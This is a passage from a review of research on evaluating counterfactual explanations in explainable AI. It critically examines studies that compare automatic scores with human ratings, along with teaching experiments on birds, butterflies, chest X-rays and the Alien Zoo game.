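Papers usually report several scores together, so Liedeker and colleagues also tested whether combinations could predict ratings. They tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of predictive model, and measured success on counterfactuals left out of the fitting:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (q_i-\hat q_i)^2}{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}$$

Here $q_i$ is the actual rating of counterfactual $i$, $\hat q_i$ is the predicted rating and $\bar q$ is the average rating. A perfect prediction gives an $R^2$ of 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse than that guess gives a negative number. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did best, but their mean $R^2$ was still −0.474. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the study's detailed example, the best random forest reached 0.33 with three scores, and adding more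 scores lowered it. That 0.33 overstates how well the scores predict ratings, because it is the best of 127 attempts.

Liedeker and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores do not complement one another, but the evidence for that is weak. There were only 25 heart-disease explanations, so each model was trained on 20 and tested on the other five. With seven inputs and 20 examples, a model can easily fit noise, and adding a score may make its predictions worse even if that score contains useful information.

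The samples were also too small to detect weak correlations reliably. Within a single dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 but could easily have missed one of 0.3. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a score with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use. That is fair if the score is meant to replace people's judgement of a single explanation, but a weakly correlated score could still help a developer compare two methods over thousands of cases, because much of the noise averages out.

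The study also used only one method for generating counterfactuals, while *Imaginative Thought*, a review of psychological research, reports more than several hundred available algorithms. The chosen method searches for close and realistic cases, which probably narrowed the range of scores and weakened the correlations. Every counterfactual in the study was valid, so the results can't show whether people would give lower ratings to a false explanation.

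### Choosing between two suggestions

People may find it easier to choose between two suggestions than to rate one on a scale. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, a team at Pennsylvania State University asked people to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan and choose which of two changes they would rather make. The invented applications had five features: income, credit score, type of employment, education and the amount requested.

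In a pilot study, 20 crowd-workers each judged 20 pairs of suggestions. They chose the suggestion with the better proximity score 63.81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers conclude that proximity captures preferences poorly, but they had selected pairs in which plain proximity favoured one suggestion and a weighted version favoured the other. They had set the weights themselves, based on their own guesses about which changes are hard. The result therefore shows that plain proximity predicted people's choices better than the weighted version did, but not how often proximity predicts choices in general.

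The participants' comments suggest why those guesses failed. One participant would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than borrowed less, which the researchers had not expected. The team therefore gave each person separate weights in the main study:

$$\text{Weighted proximity}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{Range}_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is how hard this person finds it to change feature $i$, and $\text{Range}_i$ is the spread of that feature in the data. To estimate the weights, the team asked 41 people to choose between two suggestions in 25 scenarios and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn paired choices into a scale. If someone usually chooses borrowing less over earning more, income gets a higher weight than the loan amount.

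The team's full model first removes any suggestion that includes a change beyond what the person considers acceptable. It then predicts that the person will choose the remaining suggestion with the lowest weighted proximity.

Suppose an applicant can either earn 10,000 more or borrow 8,000 less. Incomes in the data span 100,000 and loans span 50,000, so the changes are 0.10 and 0.16 of their ranges. Earning more is therefore the closer option by plain proximity. If her weights are 2 for income and 1 for the loan, the weighted changes are 0.20 and 0.16, and the model predicts that she will borrow less. If she also considers any raise above 5,000 impossible, the first stage removes the income option before the model compares the weighted changes.

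The team reports three percentages, all for choices between two options:

| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain proximity against the researchers' weights | 20 people, 20 pairs each | 63.81% chose the option with better plain proximity |
| Each person's own weights against plain proximity | 41 people, 15 pairs each | 80.2% chose the option favoured by their own weights |
| The two-stage model | 32 selected cases | 84.37% of choices predicted correctly |

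The last figure is the least reliable. It comes from 27 correct predictions out of 32, so even if the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The person found both options acceptable in only these 32 of the 369 cases, so they test only the second stage. The team also built the model from the same study, and acknowledges that the result may partly reflect overfitting.

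The 80.2% figure is better evidence, because the team learned the weights in one session and tested them on new pairs in another. It also partly supports distance scores, because people seem to prefer easier changes, but the scores must reflect what those people find difficult.

Other studies of cost have had mixed results. The Penn State team reports that Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing evaluation functions in algorithmic recourse*, found no correlation between people's willingness to accept a suggestion and its proximity or sparsity. This is compatible with the Penn State results if the ordinary distance formula is a poor measure of effort. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators played 100 invented users with stated preferences. They preferred the suggestions of a method designed around users' costs in 57%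 of cases and those of an older method in 25%, with no preference in the rest. But the annotators were told what to want, so the result is weak evidence of what real applicants want.

All these answers are about hypothetical decisions. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) found that when people used a questionnaire to rate how actionable explanations were, their ratings agreed with other people's choices between pairs of explanations. That makes the questionnaire more credible as a measure of opinion, but neither group had to carry out the actions.

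### Training language models to predict ratings

If formulas predict ratings poorly, a language model might do better, because it has some information about what the features mean. A formula such as sparsity counts a different birthplace and a smaller loan as one change each, although nobody can change where they were born.

Domnich, Välja and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, wrote 30 scenarios that deliberately ranged from sensible to absurd. Some involved a modest pay rise, and others a different age or less education. They recruited 206 people to rate each scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities: feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. They excluded ten people whose answers looked careless, averaged the remaining ratings and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. They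 then trained language models on 80% of these results and tested them on the rest.

The best models put 85% of the test ratings in the right category, compared with 33% for random guessing, but the training data could have included the same scenarios with different questions. On six new scenarios, the best model scored 81%. It classified understandability correctly every time, but this was easier to predict because the researchers had worded every scenario clearly and no average rating fell below 3.92 out of 6. It scored 67% for feasibility and 50% for trust, meaning the belief that the suggested change would work. These two qualities are the most directly relevant to whether someone would act on a suggestion.

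Liedeker and colleagues' predictions were poor by comparison, partly because the studies used different materials. Average satisfaction in the Domnich scenarios ranged from 1.4 to 5.21 on a six-point scale, so the models were often comparing very good explanations with very bad ones. Liedeker and colleagues took all their counterfactuals from one algorithm, and the overall ratings differed little.

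Most of the qualities in the Domnich data also correlated with one another, probably because people's overall impression of an explanation affected all their ratings of it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), a follow-up analysis of the same ratings, found that the qualities other than feasibility and trust still explained 58% of the variance in satisfaction. Some of that 58% may also come from people's overall impressions.

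Domnich and colleagues warn that developers who optimise explanations for a model's predicted ratings may be "gaming" the system. This could do harm in the case of fairness, which the study defines as avoiding sensitive features, with suggestions involving gender or age as examples of poor fairness. A counterfactual that reveals a refusal based on sex would probably get a very low fairness rating, even though the applicant needs it to contest the decision. A program that filtered out low-rated explanations would hide the discrimination without changing the model.

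Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) used three of these questions in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* to compare methods that edit a text until a model classifies it differently. They reported that people preferred their method, based on three raters and ten news articles. One question asked whether the counterfactual offered practical and realistic actions, which makes sense for a loan applicant but hardly for a news article labelled as business instead of sport.

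### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

A person can sincerely give an explanation top marks and still do worse at the task than someone who disliked theirs. This could easily happen to the trainee who sees only Set A, the two counterfactuals that change only income. His income rule is simple and fits everything he has seen, so he may rate the explanations as clear, complete and satisfying. Because he doesn't know that anything is missing, we can't tell from his ratings that he will misjudge high earners with large debts, but testing him on a few indebted applicants would show it.

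Asking people whether an explanation helped them does not establish whether it did. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questions from earlier studies, including whether clinicians agree that a system called CORONET "helps me in making safe clinical decisions on patient management". The answers show whether clinicians believe the system makes their decisions safer. To find out whether they are right, researchers would have to compare their decisions with those of similar clinicians who worked without the system. Clinicians cannot judge this from memory, because they never see how they would have decided the same case without help.

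A good explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care doctors, used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that explained itself in plain language, and warns that a polished explanation can leave users with "an unearned sense of expertise". Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The physicians gave the best ratings to a written report combined with a box marking the relevant part of the image. Yet across the explanation formats tested, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses. To find out whether the explanations caused that trust, researchers would need to show other physicians the same diagnoses without explanations.

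Extra trust helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong, so a trust score means little without a record of which advice people followed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, rates counterfactuals and other example-based explanations favourably. The strongest evidence it cites is an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactuals did better than two kinds of saliency map on every measure, including trust and satisfaction.

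Researchers can use satisfaction ratings to compare how people receive different kinds of explanation. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), participants who saw counterfactual explanations gave an average total satisfaction score of 27.83, against 22.79 for those who saw causal explanations, which state why the model gave its output. A control group that saw only descriptions scored in between. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) described a study with clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. A hospital could reasonably use this finding when deciding how to talk to patients, but could not infer from it that patients given counterfactuals would remember more, choose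 better treatments or question a wrong diagnosis.

Ratings are most relevant when an explanation is meant to help someone reverse a decision, because an applicant who dislikes a suggestion may never follow it. Researchers still have to check that the suggested change would reverse the decision and, ideally, find out later whether applicants made it.

The weak correlations that Liedeker and colleagues found show that common scores are poor substitutes for people's opinions, but not that the scores are poor predictors of learning or good decisions, because the study measured neither. People could find a sparse counterfactual boring and still learn well from it. In one experiment on automated decisions, people liked a ranked list of reasons least, but it served them as well as the other formats or better. Some researchers therefore measure performance directly. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues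 (2026), for example, compared how different formats for explanations written by a language model affected physicians' diagnostic accuracy.

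## Teaching experiments with images

Since 2019, several research groups have used counterfactual explanations to teach people to recognise birds, butterflies and other things in pictures, then tested them without help. Similar species suit this kind of machine teaching because most people can't tell them apart at first, a network can learn to do so from labelled photographs, and every test question has a right answer. The tests compare people's answers with the true species, so they measure how well people learn the subject rather than how well they predict the network's answers.

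### Feedback after an error, then a test

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, designed an experiment that later researchers adapted. Each session teaches two species:

1. The learner sees a photograph of a bird and two options called Alpha and Bravo, each with an example photograph.
2. She chooses one of them.
3. If she is wrong, she gets feedback. Only the content of this feedback differs between the conditions of the experiment.
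4. After nine photographs the examples disappear. She labels five more birds from memory, with no feedback.

Suppose the bird is a crested auklet and the learner chooses red-faced cormorant. With the simplest feedback, she learns only that she is wrong. A saliency map marks the parts of the photograph that counted most towards the network's answer, "crested auklet". These might be the crown, neck and beak, although some of them look similar on a cormorant. The counterfactual feedback marks one region in her photograph and one in a photograph of a cormorant, here the beak in each. If the auklet's beak looked like the cormorant's, the network would rate "cormorant" as more likely.

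The counterfactual therefore also shows the learner the region that separates the species she chose from the correct one. A different mistake often produces a different explanation. When Goyal and colleagues changed the alternative species but kept the same photograph, the program marked the same region only 42% of the time.

To find the regions, the program swaps parts of the two photographs inside the network, which describes each photograph as a grid of 7 × 7 cells:

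$$f(I^*)=(\mathbf{1}-a)\circ f(I)+a\circ P f(I')$$

Here $f(I)$ is the network's description of the learner's photograph, and $f(I')$ is its description of a second photograph. The list $a$ has 49 entries, with a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell. $P$ rearranges the second photograph's cells so that any of them can replace any cell in the first. The program tries all 2,401 single swaps, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the other species, and repeats until the network's answer changes.

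For similar-looking species, the answer changed after 5.3 swaps on average, so the first swap alone would usually fail a validity check. Some later experiments still showed learners only that swap.

### The results from 2019

Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning each completed about six sessions of just under four minutes. Their average test accuracy was 78.77% with counterfactual feedback, 74.29% with saliency maps and 71.09% when they learned only that they were wrong. Guessing would have given 50%.

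These differences are too uncertain to establish that counterfactuals teach better. Researchers usually require 95% confidence. The advantage over simple feedback reached 87%, so a gap that large would arise by chance about 13 times in 100 if counterfactuals made no difference. The advantage over saliency maps reached only 51%, so chance would produce such a gap about half the time. Goyal and colleagues reported both confidence levels and called for further study of the comparison with saliency maps.

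The students gave roughly 800 test answers, but answers from the same person are not independent, and a sample-size calculation would have shown that detecting a gap of four or five points takes many more than 26 students. Students also saw explanations only after errors, which limits how much the explanations can help. A student who labels six of the nine training photographs correctly sees just three explanations before the test.

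The team also ran a smaller study in which nine people who knew nothing about machine learning each completed five sessions. They scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without explanations. This gap of almost 11 points is larger than the graduate students' gap and suggests that the benefit does not depend on knowing how networks work. With nine people, though, one or two quick learners could account for much of the gap.

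Later work has sometimes overstated these results. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) wrote in *SCOUT* that the experiments showed counterfactual feedback was "much more effective" than telling learners whether they were right.

### Lighting up the right region

Wang and Vasconcelos noticed that Goyal's learners could have learned from any part of a photograph, because they saw the whole image with a box around the important region. In their SCOUT experiment, they darkened everything outside the highlighted regions and told learners to ignore the dark parts.

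SCOUT also finds the regions in a faster way, by multiplying three heatmaps of the same image:

$$d(x)=a_A(x)\cdot\bar a_B(x)\cdot a_s(x)$$

The first map, $a_A$, is high where the image supports the right species. The second, $\bar a_B$, is high where the image gives little support to the alternative. The third, $a_s$, is high where the network is confident. With invented values, a distinctive throat might get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65, while a wing that looks the same on both species gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.08. The program then does the same for a photograph of the other species, with the roles reversed. It never changes the image or checks that the network's answer flips, so these are counterfactual explanations only in a loose sense and are closer to saliency maps for the difference between two species.

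The experiment taught learners to distinguish only two species, the hooded warbler (*Setophaga citrina*) and the Kentucky warbler, which people cannot tell apart by colour alone. Learners first saw 20 photographs and could answer "don't know", which all of them did every time. They then studied ten pairs of photographs with highlighted regions and answered 20 two-option questions.

| What learners saw in the ten pairs | Average test accuracy |
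|---|---|
| SCOUT's regions lit, the rest dark | 95% |
| Whole photographs lit | 77% |
| Randomly chosen regions lit, the rest dark | 60% |

The comparison with whole photographs matters most to a teacher because it shows what the explanation adds to the same ten pairs. Learners who saw the explanation got between three and four more answers right out of 20. The gap between 95% with the explanation and 60% with random highlights is larger but less useful to a teacher, because a random highlight can hide the feature that learners need. Learners given random highlights did worse than people who had no guidance.

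An 18-point gain would be large if it held for other birds. But the paper's main text gives neither the number of learners nor a margin of error, and a test on one pair of species can't show how well SCOUT would work on others. Wang and Vasconcelos also describe the result as a rise from chance level to 95%. Nobody guessed in the first test, so the 50% starting point is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

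### Explanations or better examples?

In *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition* (2021), Wang and Vasconcelos wanted to teach crowd-workers to label images that normally require an expert, so that the labels could train a better classifier. A teacher with limited time can explain each example better or choose better examples, and they tried both. They called the whole system MEMORABLE and its teaching method CMaxGrad.

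CMaxGrad builds on MaxGrad, an earlier method for choosing examples. A network stands in for the learner. At each step, MaxGrad picks the image that this network gets most badly wrong, adds it to the lesson and retrains the network. CMaxGrad also takes the explanation into account:

$$\xi_c=\alpha\,\xi(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\xi(c(x))$$

$\xi(x)$ measures the stand-in network's error on the whole image, and $\xi(c(x))$ measures its error on the highlighted region alone. With $\alpha$ set to 0.5, both count equally. The program uses the network's errors to choose the examples before any person sees the lesson. The human learner's errors determine only the feedback. For example, someone who mistakes a viceroy butterfly for a monarch sees the regions that SCOUT identified as distinguishing the two species.

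The tasks were harder than choosing between two birds. One had five butterfly species and the other had three similar Chinese characters, so guessing would be right 20% and 33% of the time, respectively. Each condition had 40 crowd-workers, who saw 20 teaching images and then labelled 20 test images without feedback. In the paper's supplement, Wang and Vasconcelos also report results from adding counterfactual explanations without changing the choice of examples, so the effect of the explanations can be separated from the effect of the choice of examples.

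| Choice of examples | Feedback after an error | Butterflies | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct label | 65.2% | 47.1% |
| Random | Label and counterfactual | 74.6% | 71.1% |
| MaxGrad | Correct label | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| MaxGrad | Label and counterfactual | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| CMaxGrad | Label and counterfactual | 84.1% | 84.6% |

When learners saw random examples, counterfactuals raised their accuracy by about 9 points for butterflies and 24 for characters. Better examples without any explanation raised it by 15 points for butterflies and 35 for characters. Adding counterfactuals to the better examples added only 2 or 3 points, and choosing the examples and explanations together added about one more.

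Wang and Vasconcelos's figures do not support their claim that CMaxGrad's advantage over MaxGrad is significant. The differences were 3.8 and 2.7 points, but with 40 people in each group and standard deviations between 13 and 20 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points either way. The 24-point gain with random examples is much too large to be noise if those learners varied as much as the others did. The 9-point gain for butterflies is borderline.

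Explanations and good examples may help learners in partly the same way. According to the supplement, the selection methods tend to pick images with unusual poses, low resolution or a partly hidden subject. A learner who can't rely on the butterfly's general look has to find the distinguishing feature, and the highlighted region shows her that same feature. This would explain why the explanations added so little to the better examples, although the experiment did not test it.

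EXPLAIN, a saliency-based method that also chooses its own examples, scored 68.3% and 65.4%, below both MaxGrad without explanations and random examples with counterfactuals. This comparison favours counterfactuals over saliency maps more clearly than Goyal's did, but it does not isolate the effect of explanation type because EXPLAIN also used different examples.

The researchers also trained a classifier on labels that workers gave to unfamiliar photographs after lessons on five species of gull. A classifier trained only on a small set of expert labels reached 58.3% accuracy. Labels from workers taught by CMaxGrad raised this to 60.2%, while labels from workers taught by MaxGrad lowered it to 56.3%.

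### Matching the same body part

A highlight that pairs one bird's wing with another bird's head may confuse a learner. Such mismatches were common in the early methods. Goyal and colleagues reported that the two regions marked by their method showed the same body part only 20% of the time.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, changed the search to favor swaps between matching parts. A second network, trained without labels, estimates how likely two cells are to show the same part, and the program weighs this against the effect on the classifier's answer. In their benchmark on bird photographs, the first swap matched body parts 39.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for Goyal's method and 18.1% for SCOUT. This match rate is an intrinsic score, and the team then tested whether better matching goes with better learning. Of these image studies, this one comes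 closest to checking an intrinsic score against what people learn.

The experiment involved 155 pairs of species and 25 crowd-workers. For each pair, a worker looked at ten test photographs, studied ten pairs of training photographs, and then labelled the test photographs. The display blurred everything outside the highlighted regions. All three methods used the same photographs and network, and the explanations showed only the first swap.

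| Method that chose the regions | Test accuracy, randomly chosen photographs | Test accuracy, photographs chosen for better matching |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, by Wang and Vasconcelos | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

For the first column, the researchers chose pairs of photographs at random and explained them with each method as usual. This is the fair comparison, and the new method leads by only 3 or 4 points; no margin of error is given. For the second column, the researchers picked photographs on which their method matched body parts better than the other two did. Its lead grew to 18 or 19 points, mostly because learners did much worse with the other methods.

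The second column uses photographs on which the rivals were known to fail, so it can't show how much better the new method is in general. It does support the narrower claim that mismatched regions hinder learning, because the photographs were the same for every method and the gap in learning grew with the gap in matching. But the methods may have differed in other ways on those photographs, such as how often they marked the background. A stronger test would score every explanation and check whether matching predicts learning within a single method.

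The more common scores would not have predicted this result. The teaching experiment used a version of the method that takes its replacement regions from a single photograph. In that version, flipping the answer took an average of 6.8 swaps with the preference for matching parts and 5.5 without it. The preference therefore made the explanations worse by the usual standard of sparsity, but learners did at least as well with them. A developer who kept only the sparsest method would have rejected the one that taught best. Learners never saw the later swaps, though, so this doesn't show that extra changes are harmless.

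Every group in this experiment received some kind of counterfactual explanation, so the results don't show whether any of the three methods was better than plain photographs alone.

### What a highlight might be doing

The bird studies from 2019 to 2022 are early work, and all of them taught people by highlighting parts of real photographs, much as a field guide prints a small arrow next to a bird's throat. The highlights may have helped just by showing people where to look, without learners having to think about what would have changed the network's answer.

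The evidence is compatible with the idea that counterfactual explanations help only by showing people where to look. Goyal's saliency maps also pointed to a part of the bird, and the counterfactuals did not clearly beat them. In the SCOUT experiment, the comparison with random highlights showed that location matters, but it would also matter if an arrow marked the region. Researchers could test whether the contrast between species adds anything by marking the same regions for another group without showing the comparison. They could also have an expert mark the regions for a group, which would provide the baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend. None of these experiments included either group.

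If the aim is to teach people about birds, it may not matter why the highlights work. It matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for a counterfactual program, because hand-drawn arrows could be enough for two species. With two hundred species, there are 19,900 pairs that people could confuse, and automatic highlights would save an expert a lot of work.

The two-species format also makes the learner's job unusually easy. Someone who notices that one bird has a yellow throat and the other a black one can answer every question, but that rule may fail once a third species has a yellow throat. Only the butterfly, character and gull lessons used more than two options. All the tests came directly after the lesson. A learner who scores 95% a few minutes after studying ten pairs may remember little the following week, and she could forget a highlighted feature faster than one she found herself.

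### Generated images

Newer methods produce a whole changed image, so learners can compare two versions of the same butterfly that ideally differ only in the features that distinguish the species. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* with monarch and viceroy butterflies and with two types of simulated black hole, MAD and SANE. The black holes are an interesting case for teaching because astronomers had no established description of how the two types differ in appearance.

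The method starts with a numerical summary of an image, $c$, and moves it towards the other class:

$$\hat c=c+\omega\,\Delta c$$

$\Delta c$ is the average summary of the target class minus the average summary of the original class, and $\omega$ sets the size of the step. An image generator then redraws the picture from $\hat c$, reusing information from the original to keep the rest the same. This step uses no classifier, so the result shows how two collections of images differ. It explains a particular model's decision only if that model relies on the same differences, but this is not a disadvantage when the goal is to learn the subject.

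The study compared three groups of ten people. One studied ordinary, unpaired images of both classes, another studied counterfactuals from the best rival method, and the third studied DIFFusion's counterfactuals.

| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Counterfactuals from the best rival method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| DIFFusion's counterfactuals | 90.8% | 87.8% |

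DIFFusion's advantage over ordinary images was statistically significant for both tasks ($p=0.016$ and $p=0.004$), but its size is very uncertain because each group had only ten people. The gain was 12 points for black holes (plus or minus about 10) and 26 points for butterflies (plus or minus about 17). Even so, this is better evidence for a benefit than the 2019 bird experiment provided.

The rival counterfactuals were also changed versions of images, but they taught people no better than ordinary images did, so the format alone does not explain DIFFusion's success. A positive result for one method is therefore weak evidence about counterfactual explanations in general, and a teacher would have to test the particular images she plans to use.

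Generated counterfactuals can also teach the wrong thing. Chiquier and colleagues turned photographs of squirreltail, a grass from dry climates, into images of Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones. The background changed more than the plant because the photographs of the two grasses differed most in their surroundings. A learner might do well on test photographs from the same collection by looking at the landscape, but be unable to identify either plant in a garden.

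### Counterfactual X-rays for medical learners

Radiology would be a more consequential use. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, recruited 26 medical students and 16 doctors for an online study. Their program took a real X-ray of a patient who was healthy, had pneumonia or had a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and generated versions of the same chest with each of the other two conditions. These images are meant to show how the patient's X-ray would have looked with a different diagnosis, rather than what would have changed a model's answer.

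To explore learning, the study had participants complete 18 rounds in which they saw a real X-ray and two generated versions of it, and had to pick the version that showed a named condition. Their accuracy was 6.8% higher in the second half than in the first ($p=0.04$), while their confidence stayed the same.

The participants may have learned something about X-rays, but the study can't show that they did. They received no feedback on their answers, and the study had no comparison group that practised on ordinary X-rays and no later test without the counterfactuals. People often improve at an unfamiliar online task because they get used to it. Participants also answered on a sliding scale and earned more for choosing the right side more firmly, so part of the rise in measured accuracy could have come from moving the slider closer to the ends.

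In an earlier part of the study, participants diagnosed single X-rays and were significantly less accurate on generated images than on real ones. The generated images may lack some of the signs that doctors rely on or contain faults that real X-rays don't have, and a student who trained on them could learn to recognise those faults. Image quality may be less of a problem for retinal scans. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual retinal images from real ones, and it mentions medical training as a possible use.

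Mohr and colleagues recommend adding feedback that tells learners which signs to look for. For example, someone who confuses the two conditions would learn that pneumonia often appears as patchy areas of increased opacity, whereas an effusion collects low in the chest and blunts the angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. Much like the feedback in the bird experiments, this feedback contrasts the chosen answer with the right one, but a doctor can write it without generating any images.

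## Learning experiments with games and tables of data

In the image experiments, a counterfactual could help just by drawing a learner's attention to a throat or a beak. In a table with five numbers, the learner can already see every value, so a counterfactual has to help in some other way, such as by showing which number matters and how much it has to change. Some of the experiments with tables use invented rules, so the researchers know exactly what there is to learn.

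### The Alien Zoo

Kuhl and colleagues use an online game called the Alien Zoo, in which the player looks after a pack of aliens and has to find out what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, she chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants, which differ only in colour. A model predicts how the pack will do on that diet, and the pack grows or shrinks, though never below two aliens. After every second round, the game shows the player's last two choices and their results. Players who get counterfactuals also see, for each choice, a diet that would have given a better result, unless the diet they chose was already close to the best.

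The model learned from invented data in which some of the plants make no difference. In the 2022 experiment, the growth rate followed this rule, where $p_2$ is the number of leaves of plant 2, and so on:

$$\text{growth rises linearly with } p_2 \quad\text{only if}\quad p_4\in\{1,2\}\ \text{ or }\ p_5\geq 4$$

If a player picks three leaves of plant 2 and none of plants 4 or 5, adding more of plant 2 will not help her pack until she also adds one leaf of plant 4 or four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 never affect the pack.

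Other experiments with the game changed the rule, which made good diets easier or harder to find by luck.

| Experiment | Plant 2 helps only with | Share of all diets that meet this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Closest or plausible counterfactuals | 1–2 leaves of plant 4, or at least 4 of plant 5 | 59% |
| Counterfactuals or no explanation, harder version | 1–2 leaves of plant 4, and at least 4 of plant 5 | 12% |
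| Counterfactuals or no explanation, easier version | 1–2 leaves of plant 4 | 29% |
| Better or worse outcomes | 1–2 leaves of plant 4 | 29% |

The advantage of an invented domain is that all players start from the same point, because nobody knows what these aliens eat. In an experiment about loans, someone who already knows that high earners are more likely to get credit could do well without learning anything from the explanations, and someone with a mistaken belief about lending might ignore them.

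### Counterfactuals or no explanation

In *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) tested whether counterfactuals help at all. Every player saw a summary of their last two choices, and about half also saw counterfactuals. The researchers recruited 45 online workers for each of two experiments. After removing careless players, they analysed 39 in the first experiment and 43 in the second.

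In the harder version, no player without counterfactuals had a pack larger than the minimum of two by the last round. Players with counterfactuals improved steadily and were significantly ahead from round 9 onward, by at least 1.7 standard deviations. In the easier version, some players learned without explanations, but those with counterfactuals were ahead from round 5 onward, by at least 1.5 standard deviations. These effects are very large, but their exact size is uncertain because the groups were small.

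After the game, players said which plants mattered and which did not, and got a score out of five for each question. In the harder version, players with counterfactuals scored 3.0 for the relevant plants and 3.2 for the irrelevant ones, compared with 1.9 and 2.4 for players without them. In the easier version, the scores did not differ significantly, but every player with counterfactuals recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57% of those without.

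The players' opinions of the feedback matched their results. In the harder version, players with counterfactuals rated its helpfulness 3.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 for those without. The lower rating is not surprising, since a summary of failed diets is little help to a player whose pack has shrunk to two.

These results show that counterfactuals helped people play the game, but it is less clear that they taught people the rule. Each counterfactual is a complete diet that the model rates above the player's own, so a player can copy it in the next round and get a better result without understanding why. Players given counterfactuals are never tested without them, so the size of the pack reflects both what they have learned and how far they follow suggestions. The questions about plants come closer to an unaided test, and in the easier version the answers showed no clear overall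 benefit from counterfactuals.

A different control group could help to show whether players benefit from the contrast between a diet and its counterfactual or just from seeing good diets. Players in this group would see good diets unrelated to their own choices. If they did as well as the players who saw counterfactuals, the benefit would come from seeing good diets. Kuhl and colleagues also propose comparing real counterfactuals with nonsensical ones.

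### Closest or plausible counterfactuals

In the 2022 experiment, all players received counterfactuals. One group saw the closest diet that would have done better, while the other saw only diets from the model's training data, a strict way to make counterfactuals computationally plausible. Kuhl and colleagues expected players to learn better from the plausible ones, because repeatedly seeing typical examples might give them a more accurate picture of the data.

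The researchers recruited 100 people and, using rules set in advance, excluded 26 who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers. Of the 74 who remained, 40 saw the closest counterfactuals and 34 saw the plausible ones. Because 16 of the 26 excluded people came from the plausible group, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the explanations they saw.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs, leading by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 ($p=0.012$) and 1.10 in round 12 ($p<0.001$). The groups did not differ significantly in earlier rounds or on average over the whole game ($p=0.112$). The evidence for a difference is that their packs developed differently over time ($p=0.017$). This effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in pack size that the rest of the statistical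 model left unexplained ($\eta_p^2=0.029$).

The scoring may exaggerate the late lead. In this version, each round multiplies the pack by a growth rate between 0 and 2, so small differences build up. For example, if one player feeds the aliens slightly better than another, so that a pack of 10 grows by a factor of 1.3 per round instead of 1.2, that player has about 233 aliens after 12 rounds instead of about 89.

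Better feeding did not go with better answers about the plants.

| Average score | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant plants, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Irrelevant plants, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| "Feedback was helpful", out of 5 | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| "I could use the feedback", out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.61 |

On both plant questions, the plausible group did significantly better than the 2.5 that random answers would give. The closest group did so only on the question about irrelevant plants. These results do not show that the plausible group knew more, because the direct comparison between the groups was not significant for either question ($p=0.255$ and $p=0.643$). Players with the closest counterfactuals may have sensed the rule without being able to state it, or they may have had better suggestions to copy.

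Players also rated the two kinds of counterfactual as equally helpful despite the difference in performance, so a developer who had only asked for ratings would have missed that difference.

### Why the closest counterfactuals may work better

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest counterfactuals felt more believable. Psychologists have found that people judge an imagined alternative to be more plausible when it resembles what really happened. A diet that differs from the player's own by one leaf is plausible in this sense, whether or not it appears in the training data. A novice also doesn't know which diets are typical in the alien world, so she can't benefit from seeing typical ones. The researchers add that a near miss may motivate players to try harder, and that larger changes may be harder to take in. They did not ask players how believable the diets were, so the experiment can't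 distinguish between these explanations.

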